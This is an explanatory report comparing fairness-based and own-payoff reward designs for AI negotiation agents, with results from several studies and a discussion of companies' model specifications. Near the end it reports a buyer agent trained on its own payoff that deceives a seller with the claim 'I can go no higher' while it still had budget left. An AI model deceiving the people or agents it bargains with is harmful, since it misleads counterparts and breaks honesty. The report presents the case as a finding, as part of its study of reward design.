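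When every agent was trained to prefer that the others have everything, the group collected far more, but most agents worked while a few ate the apples. The mixed populations with an average of 75° shared much more evenly and had the highest total in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues credit the variety of preferences, and the mixed populations did have higher median rewards overall. But the researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, so the higher average could explain some of the gain. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing raised the totals only slightly. Varied partners might still make an agent harder to exploit, which a later section examines.

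*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines a weight on the other player's reward with a separate setting for equality. With two players, its formula is

u = (αr_self^ρ + (1 − α)r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where α is now the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, uneven outcomes score worse, and at very large negative values only the smaller of the two rewards matters.

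Pairs of agents with this reward learned to share the work in Cleanup. In a harder version of the game, where half of all attempts to clean failed, both agents cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 training runs. This happened in 2 of 10 runs with the envy-and-guilt reward and never with own-payoff or joint rewards, which always produced one cleaner and one free rider. Pairs with the fairness reward also collected 0.31 points per time step, compared with 0.18 for joint-reward pairs, 0.14 for envy-and-guilt pairs and 0.12 for own-payoff pairs.

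Agents trained on the joint reward collected a smaller total than agents trained on the combined reward, even though they were trained to maximize that total, so they must have got stuck while learning. The fairness term seems to have helped by pushing both agents to learn to clean. The combined reward again came first in Harvest, with 0.72 points per step against 0.58 for the joint reward, but each method had only one training run. Changing ρ made little difference there except at an extreme setting, so most of that gain probably came from agents caring about the other agent's reward rather than about equality.

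The weights in these experiments would be strange for a bargaining agent. The Cleanup agents gave their own rewards a weight of only 0.3, with ρ = 0.2. Applied to the four deals, the formula leads A's agent to prefer deal 4 and B's agent to prefer deal 2, so each would argue for the deal that is better for the other side.

### A direct test in bargaining

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, tested the fairness reward in Deal or No Deal itself. They started from a flaw in Lewis and colleagues' method, in which the agent practised with a frozen model trained to imitate people. That model had learned from dialogues that mostly ended in agreement, so it tended to agree to almost anything. In one game it accepted 0 points while its opponent got 8. An agent that practises with such a partner learns that stubbornness earns more points, because it doesn't find out that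 people walk away.

A designer can discourage stubbornness by making the reward depend on the partner's score too, or by training the agent against a partner with whom stubbornness doesn't raise its score. Chawla and colleagues tried every combination of two rewards and three practice partners. The selfish reward was the agent's own score, and the fair reward was the Fehr–Schmidt formula with envy and guilt both set to 0.75. They first trained one agent on each reward against the imitator. They then used each of these two agents as the practice partner for two new agents, one selfish and one fair. Both sides scored zero if a dialogue reached 20 messages without a deal.

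Each of the six agents then played about 100 games against people recruited online. Every person played once and could win a bonus that depended partly on performance. The averages below count a game without a deal as zero.

| Agent's reward | Trained against | Agent's points | Human's points | Joint points | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
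| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |

On average, people earned 5.73 points with agents trained on the fair reward and 5.16 with the selfish ones. The fair agents earned at least as much for themselves as the selfish agents did, though the differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant. People were also more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better. Perhaps most useful for a developer, the fair reward worked with all three practice partners, with about one game in twenty ending without a deal in each case.

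How well the selfish reward worked depended heavily on the training partner. The selfish agent trained against the fair agent had the worst result in the table, presumably because its partner made concessions and so rewarded it for demanding them. But the selfish agent trained against another selfish agent had the highest joint score, 12.09. Its lead over the best fair agent is only 0.18 points, well within the margin of error, so it is safer to say that it matched the fair agents.

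Chawla and colleagues attribute this result to the agent's training. The selfish partner didn't give in, and the agent got zero whenever the two failed to agree within 20 messages. Since a modest deal was worth more than nothing, the agent learned to make concessions even though its reward didn't include the partner's points. A selfish A offers deal 3 to a population that refuses anything worse for the same reason.

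The walk-away rates support the explanation. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner had a joint score 1.81 points higher than the one trained against the imitator. Cutting the share of failed games from 19.8% to 9.7%, with deals of the same quality, would have raised the score by about 1.3 points. The other half a point came from better deals. This agent's completed deals averaged 13.39 points, the highest of the six agents, compared with 12.0 to 12.7 for the fair agents.

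Chawla and colleagues illustrate these better deals with a game over one book, three hats and a ball. The book was worth all 10 points to the human player. The agent valued the book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5. The agent first asked for the book, then let the human have it and took the ball and two hats, so the human scored 10 and the agent 7. The agent had given up an item worth little to itself and a lot to the human. It could have scored 8 by also taking the third hat, which was worth nothing to the human.

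The fair agents closed more deals, but those deals created less value on average. Their guilt weight of 0.75 may be partly responsible. At that weight, an agent that is ahead values its partner's points three times as much as its own, and in the four-deal example it would choose deal 4, which has the lowest total. The weight is more than twice the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis and higher than any that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Chawla and colleagues didn't test a lower one, so a fair agent with β = 0.3 or 0.5 might have done better than all six. They also trained only one agent for each combination. The margins of error cover differences between games but not between training runs, so another run might have produced a different ranking.

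Later work adds some evidence that an own-payoff reward can lead to even splits. In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) trained a selfish agent to negotiate over camping supplies, using a similar method but a stronger language model. The agent reached a deal in all 100 games against another language model, scoring 18.86 on average to its partner's 19.06.

Kwon and colleagues used that agent as a baseline for a system that gives weight to its partner's score. At each turn, the system searches for offers that maximise its own score plus a weighted share of its partner's, without being trained on a reward. It changes the weight during the negotiation, which avoids having to choose a single weight for all partners. The weight averaged about 0.7 when a partner had just made a more generous and fair offer, and 0.1 or 0.2 when the partner had become greedier.

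Against the same partner, the system averaged 21.22 points and the partner 12.98, and 16% of games ended without a deal. The system earned more for itself than the selfish agent did, but the combined total was lower and the split was much less even. It also had a set of competitive tactics and a rule for walking away, so these results can't be attributed to the changing weight alone. When the partner was told to be greedy, 85% of games ended without a deal.

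## The case for the Nash product and fair-split targets

The joint-surplus reward and the guilt weight both need a common unit for the two sides' payoffs. Supporters of the Nash product want a reward that favours balanced deals but doesn't need a common unit. The rule comes from Nash's 1950 paper, which defined the bargaining problem and proposed a solution to it.

### Four axioms and one rule

Nash left out the offers and counteroffers. He asked what properties a reasonable outcome should have, however the two sides arrive at it, and settled on four, which economists call axioms:

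- The deal is efficient.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- The choice of deal doesn't depend on the scale on which either side measures its payoffs, or on where that scale has its zero.
- If some of the other deals drop out, the chosen deal remains the choice. Economists call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the deals that leave neither side below its fallback, it selects the one with the highest value of

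(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the payoffs from the deal and d_A and d_B are the fallbacks. This is the Nash product. In the four-deal example the fallbacks are zero and the products are 22, 80, 112 and 100, so the rule selects deal 3.

The same four deals can illustrate the proof. Since units don't matter, we can divide A's payoffs by 14 and B's by 8, so that deal 3 gives each side 1. The totals of the four deals are then about 1.70, 1.93, 2 and 1.96, so no deal or lottery over the deals has a total above 2. Now suppose the two sides could divide 2 points however they like. This larger problem looks the same from both sides, so symmetry and efficiency require 1 point each, which is what deal 3 gives. Removing the extra options brings back the original problem with deal 3 still available, so by the last axiom it remains the choice. The argument works for any bargaining problem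 in which the sides can use lotteries. Roth later showed that the rule still follows if we replace the efficiency axiom with a requirement that both sides gain something. Not everyone accepts the last axiom, and a later section compares the rival rules.

The product favours balance because it responds to percentage changes. Going from deal 2 to deal 3 cuts A's gain by 30% but doubles B's, so the product rises. Going from deal 3 to deal 4 cuts A's gain by 29% and raises B's by only 25%, so it falls. A side that gets very little can easily double its gain, so very lopsided deals score poorly, but the product doesn't favour equality when it would reduce the better-off side's gain too much. If the two sides bargain only over price and both measure their gains in dollars, this problem doesn't arise, and the product is highest at an even split. In the rice example, 50 cents each gives a product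 of 2,500, while 90 and 10 give 900.

When two agents both receive the product as their reward, the same deal earns each of them the highest reward, just as it does for two joint-surplus agents. The product also avoids one of the joint-surplus reward's failures. The fifth deal in the joint-surplus discussion gave A 26 and B −1. It has the highest sum, but its product is −26, below the 0 for no deal.

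### Changing the units

The third axiom gives the Nash product its main advantage over the alternatives. Suppose B switches to a payoff unit one-third the size, so its payoffs triple numerically while the deals stay the same. The table gives the values before and after the change, with the highest in bold. The last column is the worse-off side's gain, which the egalitarian standard maximises.

| | Payoffs (A, B) | Sum | Nash product | Smaller gain |
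|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 22, 1 → 22, 3 | 23 → 25 | 22 → 66 | 1 → 3 |
| Deal 2 | 20, 4 → 20, 12 | **24** → 32 | 80 → 240 | 4 → 12 |
| Deal 3 | 14, 8 → 14, 24 | 22 → 38 | **112** → **336** | 8 → **14** |
| Deal 4 | 10, 10 → 10, 30 | 20 → **40** | 100 → 300 | **10** → 10 |

Tripling B's payoffs changes the deal with the highest sum from deal 2 to deal 4, and the egalitarian choice from deal 4 to deal 3. An agent for A with a guilt weight of 0.3 switches from deal 1 to deal 2. The Nash choice is still deal 3, because all four products triple and their order stays the same.

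Payoff scales are often arbitrary. If a developer asks each principal to rate possible deals from 0 to 100, one principal's 60 may mean something different from another's. Multiplying the principals' gains avoids the need for an exchange rate between their scales, which adding the ratings would require.

This also removes one way to cheat. If B multiplies all its reported values by ten, a joint-surplus agent switches to deal 4, B's favourite, while an agent trained on the product stays with deal 3. B can still gain by lying about its fallback. If it falsely claims that it could get 5 elsewhere, 5 is subtracted from its value for each deal, and the product becomes 14 × 3 = 42 at deal 3 and 10 × 5 = 50 at deal 4. The agent then chooses deal 4, and B gets 10 points instead of 8. Threats work through the same subtraction, as a later section explains.

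The Nash product's independence of units is a drawback when the units are comparable. If both sides count in dollars and B's stakes really are three times as large, deal 4 creates $40 of value and deal 3 creates $38, but the Nash product doesn't reflect this difference. The joint-surplus reward is better justified when the sides share a currency and can make side payments. The case for the Nash product is strongest when nobody can say how one side's points compare with the other's.

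### Turning the product into a reward

Computing the Nash product requires both sides' payoffs and both fallbacks, while an own-payoff reward requires only one side's payoff. These numbers are easy to get in Deal or No Deal, where the program assigns the values, but a company that trains an agent on records of real purchases rarely knows what its suppliers would have accepted. Only the training program uses the numbers, so the agent doesn't need to see them when it negotiates, but it has to learn to infer what the counterpart values from its behavior.

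The reward is zero whenever either side gains nothing over the fallback, so a deal that gives A 20 points and B 0 scores no better than a failed negotiation. An agent that mostly reaches such deals early in training gets little guidance. Two losses also multiply to a positive number, so a deal that leaves A 3 points and B 4 points below the fallback would earn a reward of 12 unless the developer rules it out.

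The least obvious problem comes from averaging. Nash's rule applies to expected payoffs, meaning the average each side can expect when chance plays a part. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so if the reward is the product from each game, the agent learns to raise the average of the products. For gains X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E means an average and the covariance, Cov, is positive when both sides tend to do well in the same games. The two quantities can rank strategies differently:

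| Strategy | Average gains | Product of averages | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sides take turns getting 10 and 0 | 5, 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Both get 3 every time | 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Both get 8 in half the games, with no deal in the rest | 4, 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Both get 5.5 every time | 5.5, 5.5 | 30.25 | 30.25 |

Training an agent on the average product would favor giving both sides 3 points every time over having them take turns at 10, which would rule out the turn-taking that made the coin game of Piche and colleagues profitable. It would also favor the strategy that fails in half of all games over the reliable one, even though the reliable one is better for both sides. Taking the square root of the product before averaging fixes the second problem, because the unreliable strategy then scores half of √64, or 4, while the reliable one scores 5.5. Turn-taking still scores zero, because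 one side gets nothing in each game. Applying Nash's actual rule requires averaging each side's payoffs over many games before multiplying them.

### Nash bargaining in a population of agents

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of product in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. Their small neural networks exchanged formal proposals without conversation, so the work belongs to the period before language models became dominant in negotiation research.

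They built up a population of agents in rounds. In each round they simulated games between the existing agents to estimate the average points each combination earned. They used these averages to compute a mix of opponents, trained a new agent to do as well as possible against that mix, and added it to the population. One way to choose the mix was to maximise the Nash product, which is the product of the agents' average gains. The Nash product then determined which opponents the new agent trained against, but the agent could still learn to maximise its own payoff.

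The computation uses the logarithm of the product, which is highest at the same point but has no lower peaks where a step-by-step search could get stuck. Li and colleagues prove that their search approaches the best mix, assuming every outcome is better for every player than no deal by some fixed margin. Without that margin, a gain could be zero, and its logarithm would be minus infinity.

They tested this in Colored Trails, a game in which two players each offer to trade coloured chips with a third, who can accept one of the offers. Players then spend chips to move towards a flag. They measured how far the outcomes fell short of efficient ones. The best method for choosing the mix used the Nash product, and methods based on it took five of the top six places. Practice against opponents who reach balanced, efficient deals therefore seems to help even agents with selfish rewards, at least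 in a game this small.

The agents that later played against people did not use that mix. Some instead used the Nash product to choose moves. Before each move, these agents guessed the partner's hidden values, simulated how the game might continue and scored the results by the Nash product, which steered them towards moves that seemed good for both sides. This is one way to use the product without knowing the partner's payoffs, though the result depends on the quality of the guesses. The search averaged the products from individual simulated games rather than multiplying the two sides' average payoffs, as Nash did.

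Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents with different settings and had them play one another in Deal or No Deal. They selected the two agents that earned the most for themselves, plus the one with the highest joint score and the one with the most equal scores. They added a fifth agent that didn't search and was trained by self-play on its own payoff. In 547 games, 129 people played these five agents for real money.

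| Agent | Search maximised | Human's points | Agent's points | Average of the two | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | No search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | Own payoff with inequity aversion | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | Own payoff | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | Nash product | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | Nash product | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |

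The two agents that searched on the Nash product had the highest joint scores with people. Only the fair agent's joint score came close to that of two people playing each other, who averaged 6.93 points each. Its Nash product also rose from 42.6 in games between agents to 44.2 with people. The cooperative agent's fell from 44.5 to 41.4, perhaps because it had learned conventions that people don't share.

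Most of the benefit went to the people bargaining with the fair agent, who clearly did better against it than against the self-play agent. They earned 7.39 points, more than people earned against each other. The fair agent itself earned 5.98 points, and the self-play agent earned 6.50. The margins of error for the two agents' scores overlap, so the fair agent's principal may not have lost anything, but there is no sign that it gained.

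The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the Nash product. The agents had trained against different opponents, and Li and colleagues suggest that varied opponents may explain the fair agent's success just as well as the product does. They had also picked the cooperative and fair agents because those agents had already been cooperative and fair with others. Still, the top agents on both measures, out of more than 100 candidates, had used the Nash product in their search.

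### Aiming for the middle of the price range

Another approach is to calculate a fair deal and reward the agent for getting close to it. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built a seller agent for a used-car exercise from business schools. The seller may not go below $12,500 and the buyer may not go above $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. Their method uses the egalitarian deal, which maximises the smaller of the two gains. This standard keeps Nash's symmetry axiom and a weak form of efficiency, but replaces independence of units with a requirement that a larger surplus should leave nobody worse off. In this exercise, the egalitarian standard and the Nash product both select $13,000, because both sides measure their gains in dollars and negotiate only the price.

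The reward favours the seller slightly. It equals the smaller of the two sides' gains, but is negative if the seller gets less than its fair share. Ignoring a $100 allowance for the fallback, a price of $13,000 gives a reward of 500, $13,200 gives 300 and $12,800 gives −300. Shea and Yu meant this to reflect people's concern for both fairness and their own payoff.

But below the midpoint, the formula gives the seller a higher reward for a lower price. At $12,600 the seller gains only $100 and the reward is −100, compared with −300 at $12,800. A failed negotiation gets 0, which is higher still. An agent that followed this reward and couldn't get $13,000 would do better to sell just above its limit, or not to sell at all. A separate rule limits the damage by having the seller, on its last turn, offer a price $100 above its limit or accept the buyer's offer if that is higher.

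To choose an offer, the language model GPT-3.5 first suggests five plausible prices, since people don't negotiate car prices to the cent. A tree search then explores these prices and possible replies several moves ahead, and a trained network estimates how good each resulting position is. GPT-3.5 puts the chosen price into words. Shea and Yu trained only the network, through self-play, and needed no human negotiation data.

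The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, so it has to estimate the surplus. It repeatedly aims for the midpoint between its own latest offer and either the buyer's latest offer or its own limit, whichever is higher. A buyer who keeps bidding low can pull that midpoint down. Shea and Yu prove that the expected outcome is the egalitarian deal if both sides can estimate the surplus without bias and the counterpart's target satisfies the same fairness axioms. This comes close to assuming a fair counterpart, and they acknowledge that someone could exploit the method.

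In 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4 buyer, the two sides' gains differed by $120 on average, and in more than half of the deals they were exactly equal. With GPT-4 as the seller, the average difference was $570. GPT-4's average price was $12,968, almost exactly the midpoint, but the prices in individual deals were far above or below it. A method that looks fair on average can therefore be quite unfair in most individual negotiations.

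Shea and Yu then had 30 people bargain with both sellers:

| Seller | Average price | Average difference in gains | Rated as a negotiator (1–5) | Rated as human-like (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $12,702 | $610 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Fairness-driven | $13,032 | $300 | 4.10 | 3.93 |

Only the improvement in fairness was statistically significant. The results also leave out some failures. Shea and Yu removed conversations in which their software misread or misstated a price, all those in which either seller went below its limit, and those in which a person walked away from a profitable deal. People walked away from profitable deals only with the GPT-4 seller.

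The fair target earned the seller more money from people. At these prices, GPT-4 gained $202 above its limit and the fairness-driven seller gained $532. GPT-4 had not been trained as a negotiator, and it gave in easily. A fair target makes an agent like that hold firmer. The effect was the opposite in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the fair agent let people get ahead. A more aggressive seller could do better still, at least against a machine. Shea and Yu also tested a seller trained on past human negotiations and one that used GPT-4 with a prompt improved through self-play. Both got about $13,230 from the GPT-4 buyer, compared with $13,062 for the fairness-driven seller.

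### Two rewards that resemble a Nash bargainer's

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the square root of a product,

W = √(UL),

where U is a score for the user's welfare and L is a score for what they call the model's welfare. This is the geometric mean of the two scores. For any single outcome it gives the same ranking as their product, so if either score is zero the reward is zero.

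The reward in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* has a setting, ρ, for its concern with equality. With equal weights, the reward becomes the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0. When the fallbacks are zero, the Nash product ranks riskless outcomes the same way as this geometric mean, which lies between the joint surplus and the egalitarian standard.

But the model answers maths questions, writes articles, and handles ambiguous questions and harmful requests, none of which involves bargaining. There is no deal for the user to refuse and no fallback payoff to subtract. The designers also chose what counts as welfare. The quality of the answer makes up 50% of the user's score and 40% of the model's, so the two scores mostly reward the same thing. The rest of the user's score covers length and the delay caused by long reasoning. The rest of the model's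 score covers length, the required format and a table of payoffs that the model writes as part of its reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues compared this reward with a sum that weights U and L equally:

| Task | Trained on the sum (U, L) | Trained on the geometric mean (U, L) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 |
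| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 |

In maths and writing, training on the geometric mean raised the user's score, which was the lower of the two, and slightly lowered the model's, as one would expect from a product. But the model trained on the geometric mean also had the higher sum in all four rows. The model trained on the sum therefore fell short of what was achievable on its own objective, so part of the difference comes from how well each model learned rather than from what each reward favours. People also rated the geometric-mean model's answers above those of two earlier versions, but neither version was trained on the sum, so the ratings don't help compare the two objectives.

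In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks. In three of them, the reward uses the agent's payoff from a fair deal as a reference point. In Deal or No Deal and a similar game about camping supplies, this is the most the agent's side can get from a deal that is efficient and envy-free, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's items. In a job negotiation, it is what the agent's side gets from the egalitarian deal.

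The first of these references can differ between the players. In the game from Lewis and colleagues with four books, two hats and a ball, neither player envies the other under the deal worth 10 to the first player and 6 to the second, or under the deal worth 5 to the first and 8 to the second. The first player's reference is therefore 10 and the second player's is 8, although no single deal gives both players those amounts.

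The reward places the agent's own result on an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference. With z as the agent's score and m as the reference, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the curve before a final adjustment is

1 / (1 + e^(−(z − m)/0.2)).

The adjustment rescales the reward so that a score of 0 earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1. In the example, the second player earns about 0.35 for 6 points, 0.68 for 8 and 1 for all 10. The reward doesn't depend on the counterpart's score, and it keeps rising after the agent has passed its fair share. A Nash-product agent in the second player's seat would prefer the deal worth 10 and 6 (a product of 60) to the deal worth 5 and 8 (a product of 40). An agent trained on this reward prefers the second deal because it gets 8 points instead of 6, and it would take all 10 if it could.

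So the fair deal here is a standard for grading, and the agent still works only for its own side. Hua and colleagues use it because a score of 6 can be excellent when the two sides want the same items and poor when they don't. The curve does make the agent accept more risk to get somewhat past the fair deal, and less risk to go further. With a reference of 0.5, an agent that could settle for 0.5 would accept up to a 35% chance of losing the deal to try for 0.7, compared with 29% if its reward were its score. An agent that already had 0.7 would accept up to 19% to try for 0.9, compared with 22%.

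Training raised the model's average score from 0.583 to 0.656 in Deal or No Deal and from 0.479 to 0.594 in the job negotiation, about the same as GPT-5.2's scores. Hua and colleagues wanted to remove the agreeableness that makes a good assistant a poor representative, one that reveals the principal's private information or gives way at the first sign of resistance. In their price negotiations, they dropped the fair reference and rewarded the agent for the share of the price range its side captured. After training, 78% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target price, compared with 3% before.

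## The case for an agent that represents one side only

A tenant who sends an agent to negotiate the rent wants to pay less. If the agent also counts the landlord's income as a success, it is working partly for someone who didn't hire it and who may well have an agent too. On the one-sided view, an agent should pursue only its principal's interests, and fair outcomes should come from good representation on both sides and from limits on conduct, such as a rule against lying.

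Lawyers work in roughly this way. The rules they follow restrict their methods but not their goal. A lawyer negotiating a settlement doesn't hold back even when the other side deserves more, but can't forge a document to improve the terms.

In the four-deal example, deal 1 is best for A, at 22 points, and deal 4 is best for B, at 10 points. The table shows how far each side falls short of its best deal if both agents pursue the same shared objective.

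| Shared objective | Deal | A gives up | B gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nash product | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Egalitarian standard | 4 | 12 | 0 |

Under the Nash product, A loses more than a third of what it might have had, and under the egalitarian standard it loses more than half. A could reasonably object that it never authorised its agent to give that away.

These figures are upper limits, because B's agent bargains too and A can't count on getting deal 1. Suppose two one-sided agents are equally likely to reach deal 1 or deal 4. A then averages 16 points and B 5.5. Deal 3 gives A only 2 points less than that average, and deal 2 gives A 4 more. If the agents also fail to agree in more than one negotiation in eight, A's average drops below 14, and both principals would do better with deal 3 every time. The people in Lewis and colleagues' dialogues failed to agree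 in about one game in five.

Another argument for one-sided agents, which holds however often they deadlock, is that shared objectives measure only the gains from the deal at hand. If the tenant is poor and the landlord is rich, a rent that splits those gains evenly doesn't account for the difference in wealth, and a tenant's agent that concedes for the sake of fairness may hurt the person who needed the money more. A developer who trains one-sided agents doesn't have to decide what would be fair between two people it knows little about.

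Rules of conduct are also easier to check than fair outcomes. A developer needs to know the counterpart's payoffs and fallback to score an agent on the Nash product, but can catch the agent lying about its budget using only the budget itself, which the agent's own principal supplied.

### What AI companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, has a rule for this situation. When Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents someone else, the other agent is not one of Claude's principals, even if it is another copy of Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests" in the negotiation.

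A fairness reward combines caring about the people on the other side with bargaining on their behalf. Claude can care about them, for instance by not deceiving or bullying them, and still leave it to them or their agent to argue for a better deal. Anthropic ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness to principals, so Claude should refuse an instruction to lie for a better price. It should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile.

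It is less clear how far an agent's consideration for the other side should go. Suppose A's agent could get deal 1, which leaves B with 1 point out of 23. Pressing for it looks like ordinary advocacy. But if B were a person who had plainly misunderstood the offer, a considerate negotiator might stop and explain it. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about the wellbeing of people it doesn't represent, which could support either pressing for the deal or stopping to explain it.

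OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from elsewhere, such as a quoted message or another program's output, has no authority by default. If a rival agent's messages reach the model in this way, a demand in them is information about the other side's position, not an order.

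Both companies' rules are harder to apply when a shop uses a chatbot to haggle with its customers. The customer is the model's user, and the shop is the developer (Anthropic calls it the operator). The model has some obligation to each, but the shop wants a higher price and the customer wants a lower one. OpenAI gives the developer's instructions more authority than the user's. Anthropic usually favours the operator too, but gives users some protections that the operator can't remove. So the chatbot would mainly represent the shop, but would owe the customer more than it would owe a stranger's agent.

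OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Similar reasoning counts against building one standard of fairness into every bargaining agent, since the developer would in effect be dividing the gains from its customers' deals. OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for its own revenue. This matters for bargaining too, because an agent that favoured its maker's business partners would fail its principal without being fair to anyone.

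### When one side has the better agent

If fairness is supposed to come from both sides being well represented, it matters what happens when one agent is weaker. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence from trades in real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Claude agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without checking back with anyone.

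Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that the employees met afterward to exchange the goods. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

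In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs, Anthropic found that the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. These are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

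People barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, compared with 4.06 for Haiku agents. They had seen the results of all four runs without knowing that the models differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

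Project Deal varied the model's strength but not its reward, so it doesn't show how much a principal would lose by using a fairness-trained agent. The participants were also colleagues trading spare belongings, and only 52 of them finished the survey. Still, if people can't tell a strong advocate from a weak one, they may not notice an agent that deliberately concedes. Loyalty would then matter more, because principals couldn't protect themselves by checking the results.

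The same finding casts doubt on the idea that representation will produce fairness, because people with weaker agents got worse prices and did not know to ask for a better agent. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gaps in 15,000 simulated sales between five models from 2025. In profitable deals, a buyer running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 12% of the surplus against a seller running on OpenAI's o3, while an o3 buyer kept 62% against a DeepSeek-V3 seller.

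Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee an even split either. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with a copy of itself, but 68% when o3 did. The seller in this game names the first price, and o3 used that advantage far more, opening on average at about three times its cost. A supporter of one-sided agents could accept the 68% as fair because both sides had equally capable agents, but "fair" would then describe how they bargained rather than how evenly they divided the surplus.

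Bergemann and colleagues also included sales in which the buyer's limit was below the seller's cost, so no price could benefit both. GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases when it faced an o3 buyer. If the buyer stays within its limit, the seller always loses more than the buyer gains. Training the buyer on its own payoff would reward such a sale, while training it on joint surplus would penalize it.

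### What own-payoff training teaches

Part of the case for training advocates is that ordinary assistants are poor advocates. They sometimes accept deals that lose money, though the stronger models rarely do. When a profitable deal existed, all five models in the tournament accepted a losing price less than 1% of the time. When none existed, sellers accepted a losing price in 0% to 2.3% of negotiations, averaged over their opponents. Liu and colleagues found such errors more often in other models. Their buyer, before training, offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 16%, while GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, never did.

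Conceding too quickly is a more common weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer in the tournament. It kept an average of 24% of the surplus and closed 86% of the possible deals, both the lowest of any buyer. The o3 buyer conceded most slowly and had the highest figures, 47% and 98%. With only five models, this doesn't prove that quick concessions caused the poor results, and Flash did well as a seller. But conceding quickly evidently didn't help it close deals as a buyer.

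Own-payoff training can turn a weak buyer into a very tough one. Liu and colleagues used it to raise their buyer's share of the surplus on completed deals from 24% to 84%, and its rate of agreement from 73% to 92%. Multiplying share by agreement rate gives a rough estimate of what each side got across all negotiations. Before training, the buyer got about 18% of the available surplus and the seller 56%, and the rest was lost when negotiations failed. After training, the buyer got 77% and the seller 15%. The two sides together got more because more deals closed, but the seller's loss was about 70% of the buyer's gain.

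The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and many sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers until the deal rate recovered, and later lowered them again without losing deals. Liu and colleagues attribute the later success to better persuasion.

Some of that persuasion was false. In one negotiation, the buyer had $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. It opened at $10, gradually raised its offer to $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller agreed to $30. The buyer could have paid $26 more, though many people would call its claim ordinary bluffing. Its reward gave it no reason to be truthful. An honest advocate could have made the same offer and declined to discuss its limit. A developer who wants that behaviour has to train the agent not to lie or enforce honesty some other way.

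Liu and colleagues' figures give little support to their further suggestion that general-purpose models are swayed by sellers who plead, which they call "artificial empathy". GPT-5.4's share of the surplus on completed deals was 44% with an ordinary seller and 42% with a begging one. The trained buyer's share fell more, from 84% to 70%.

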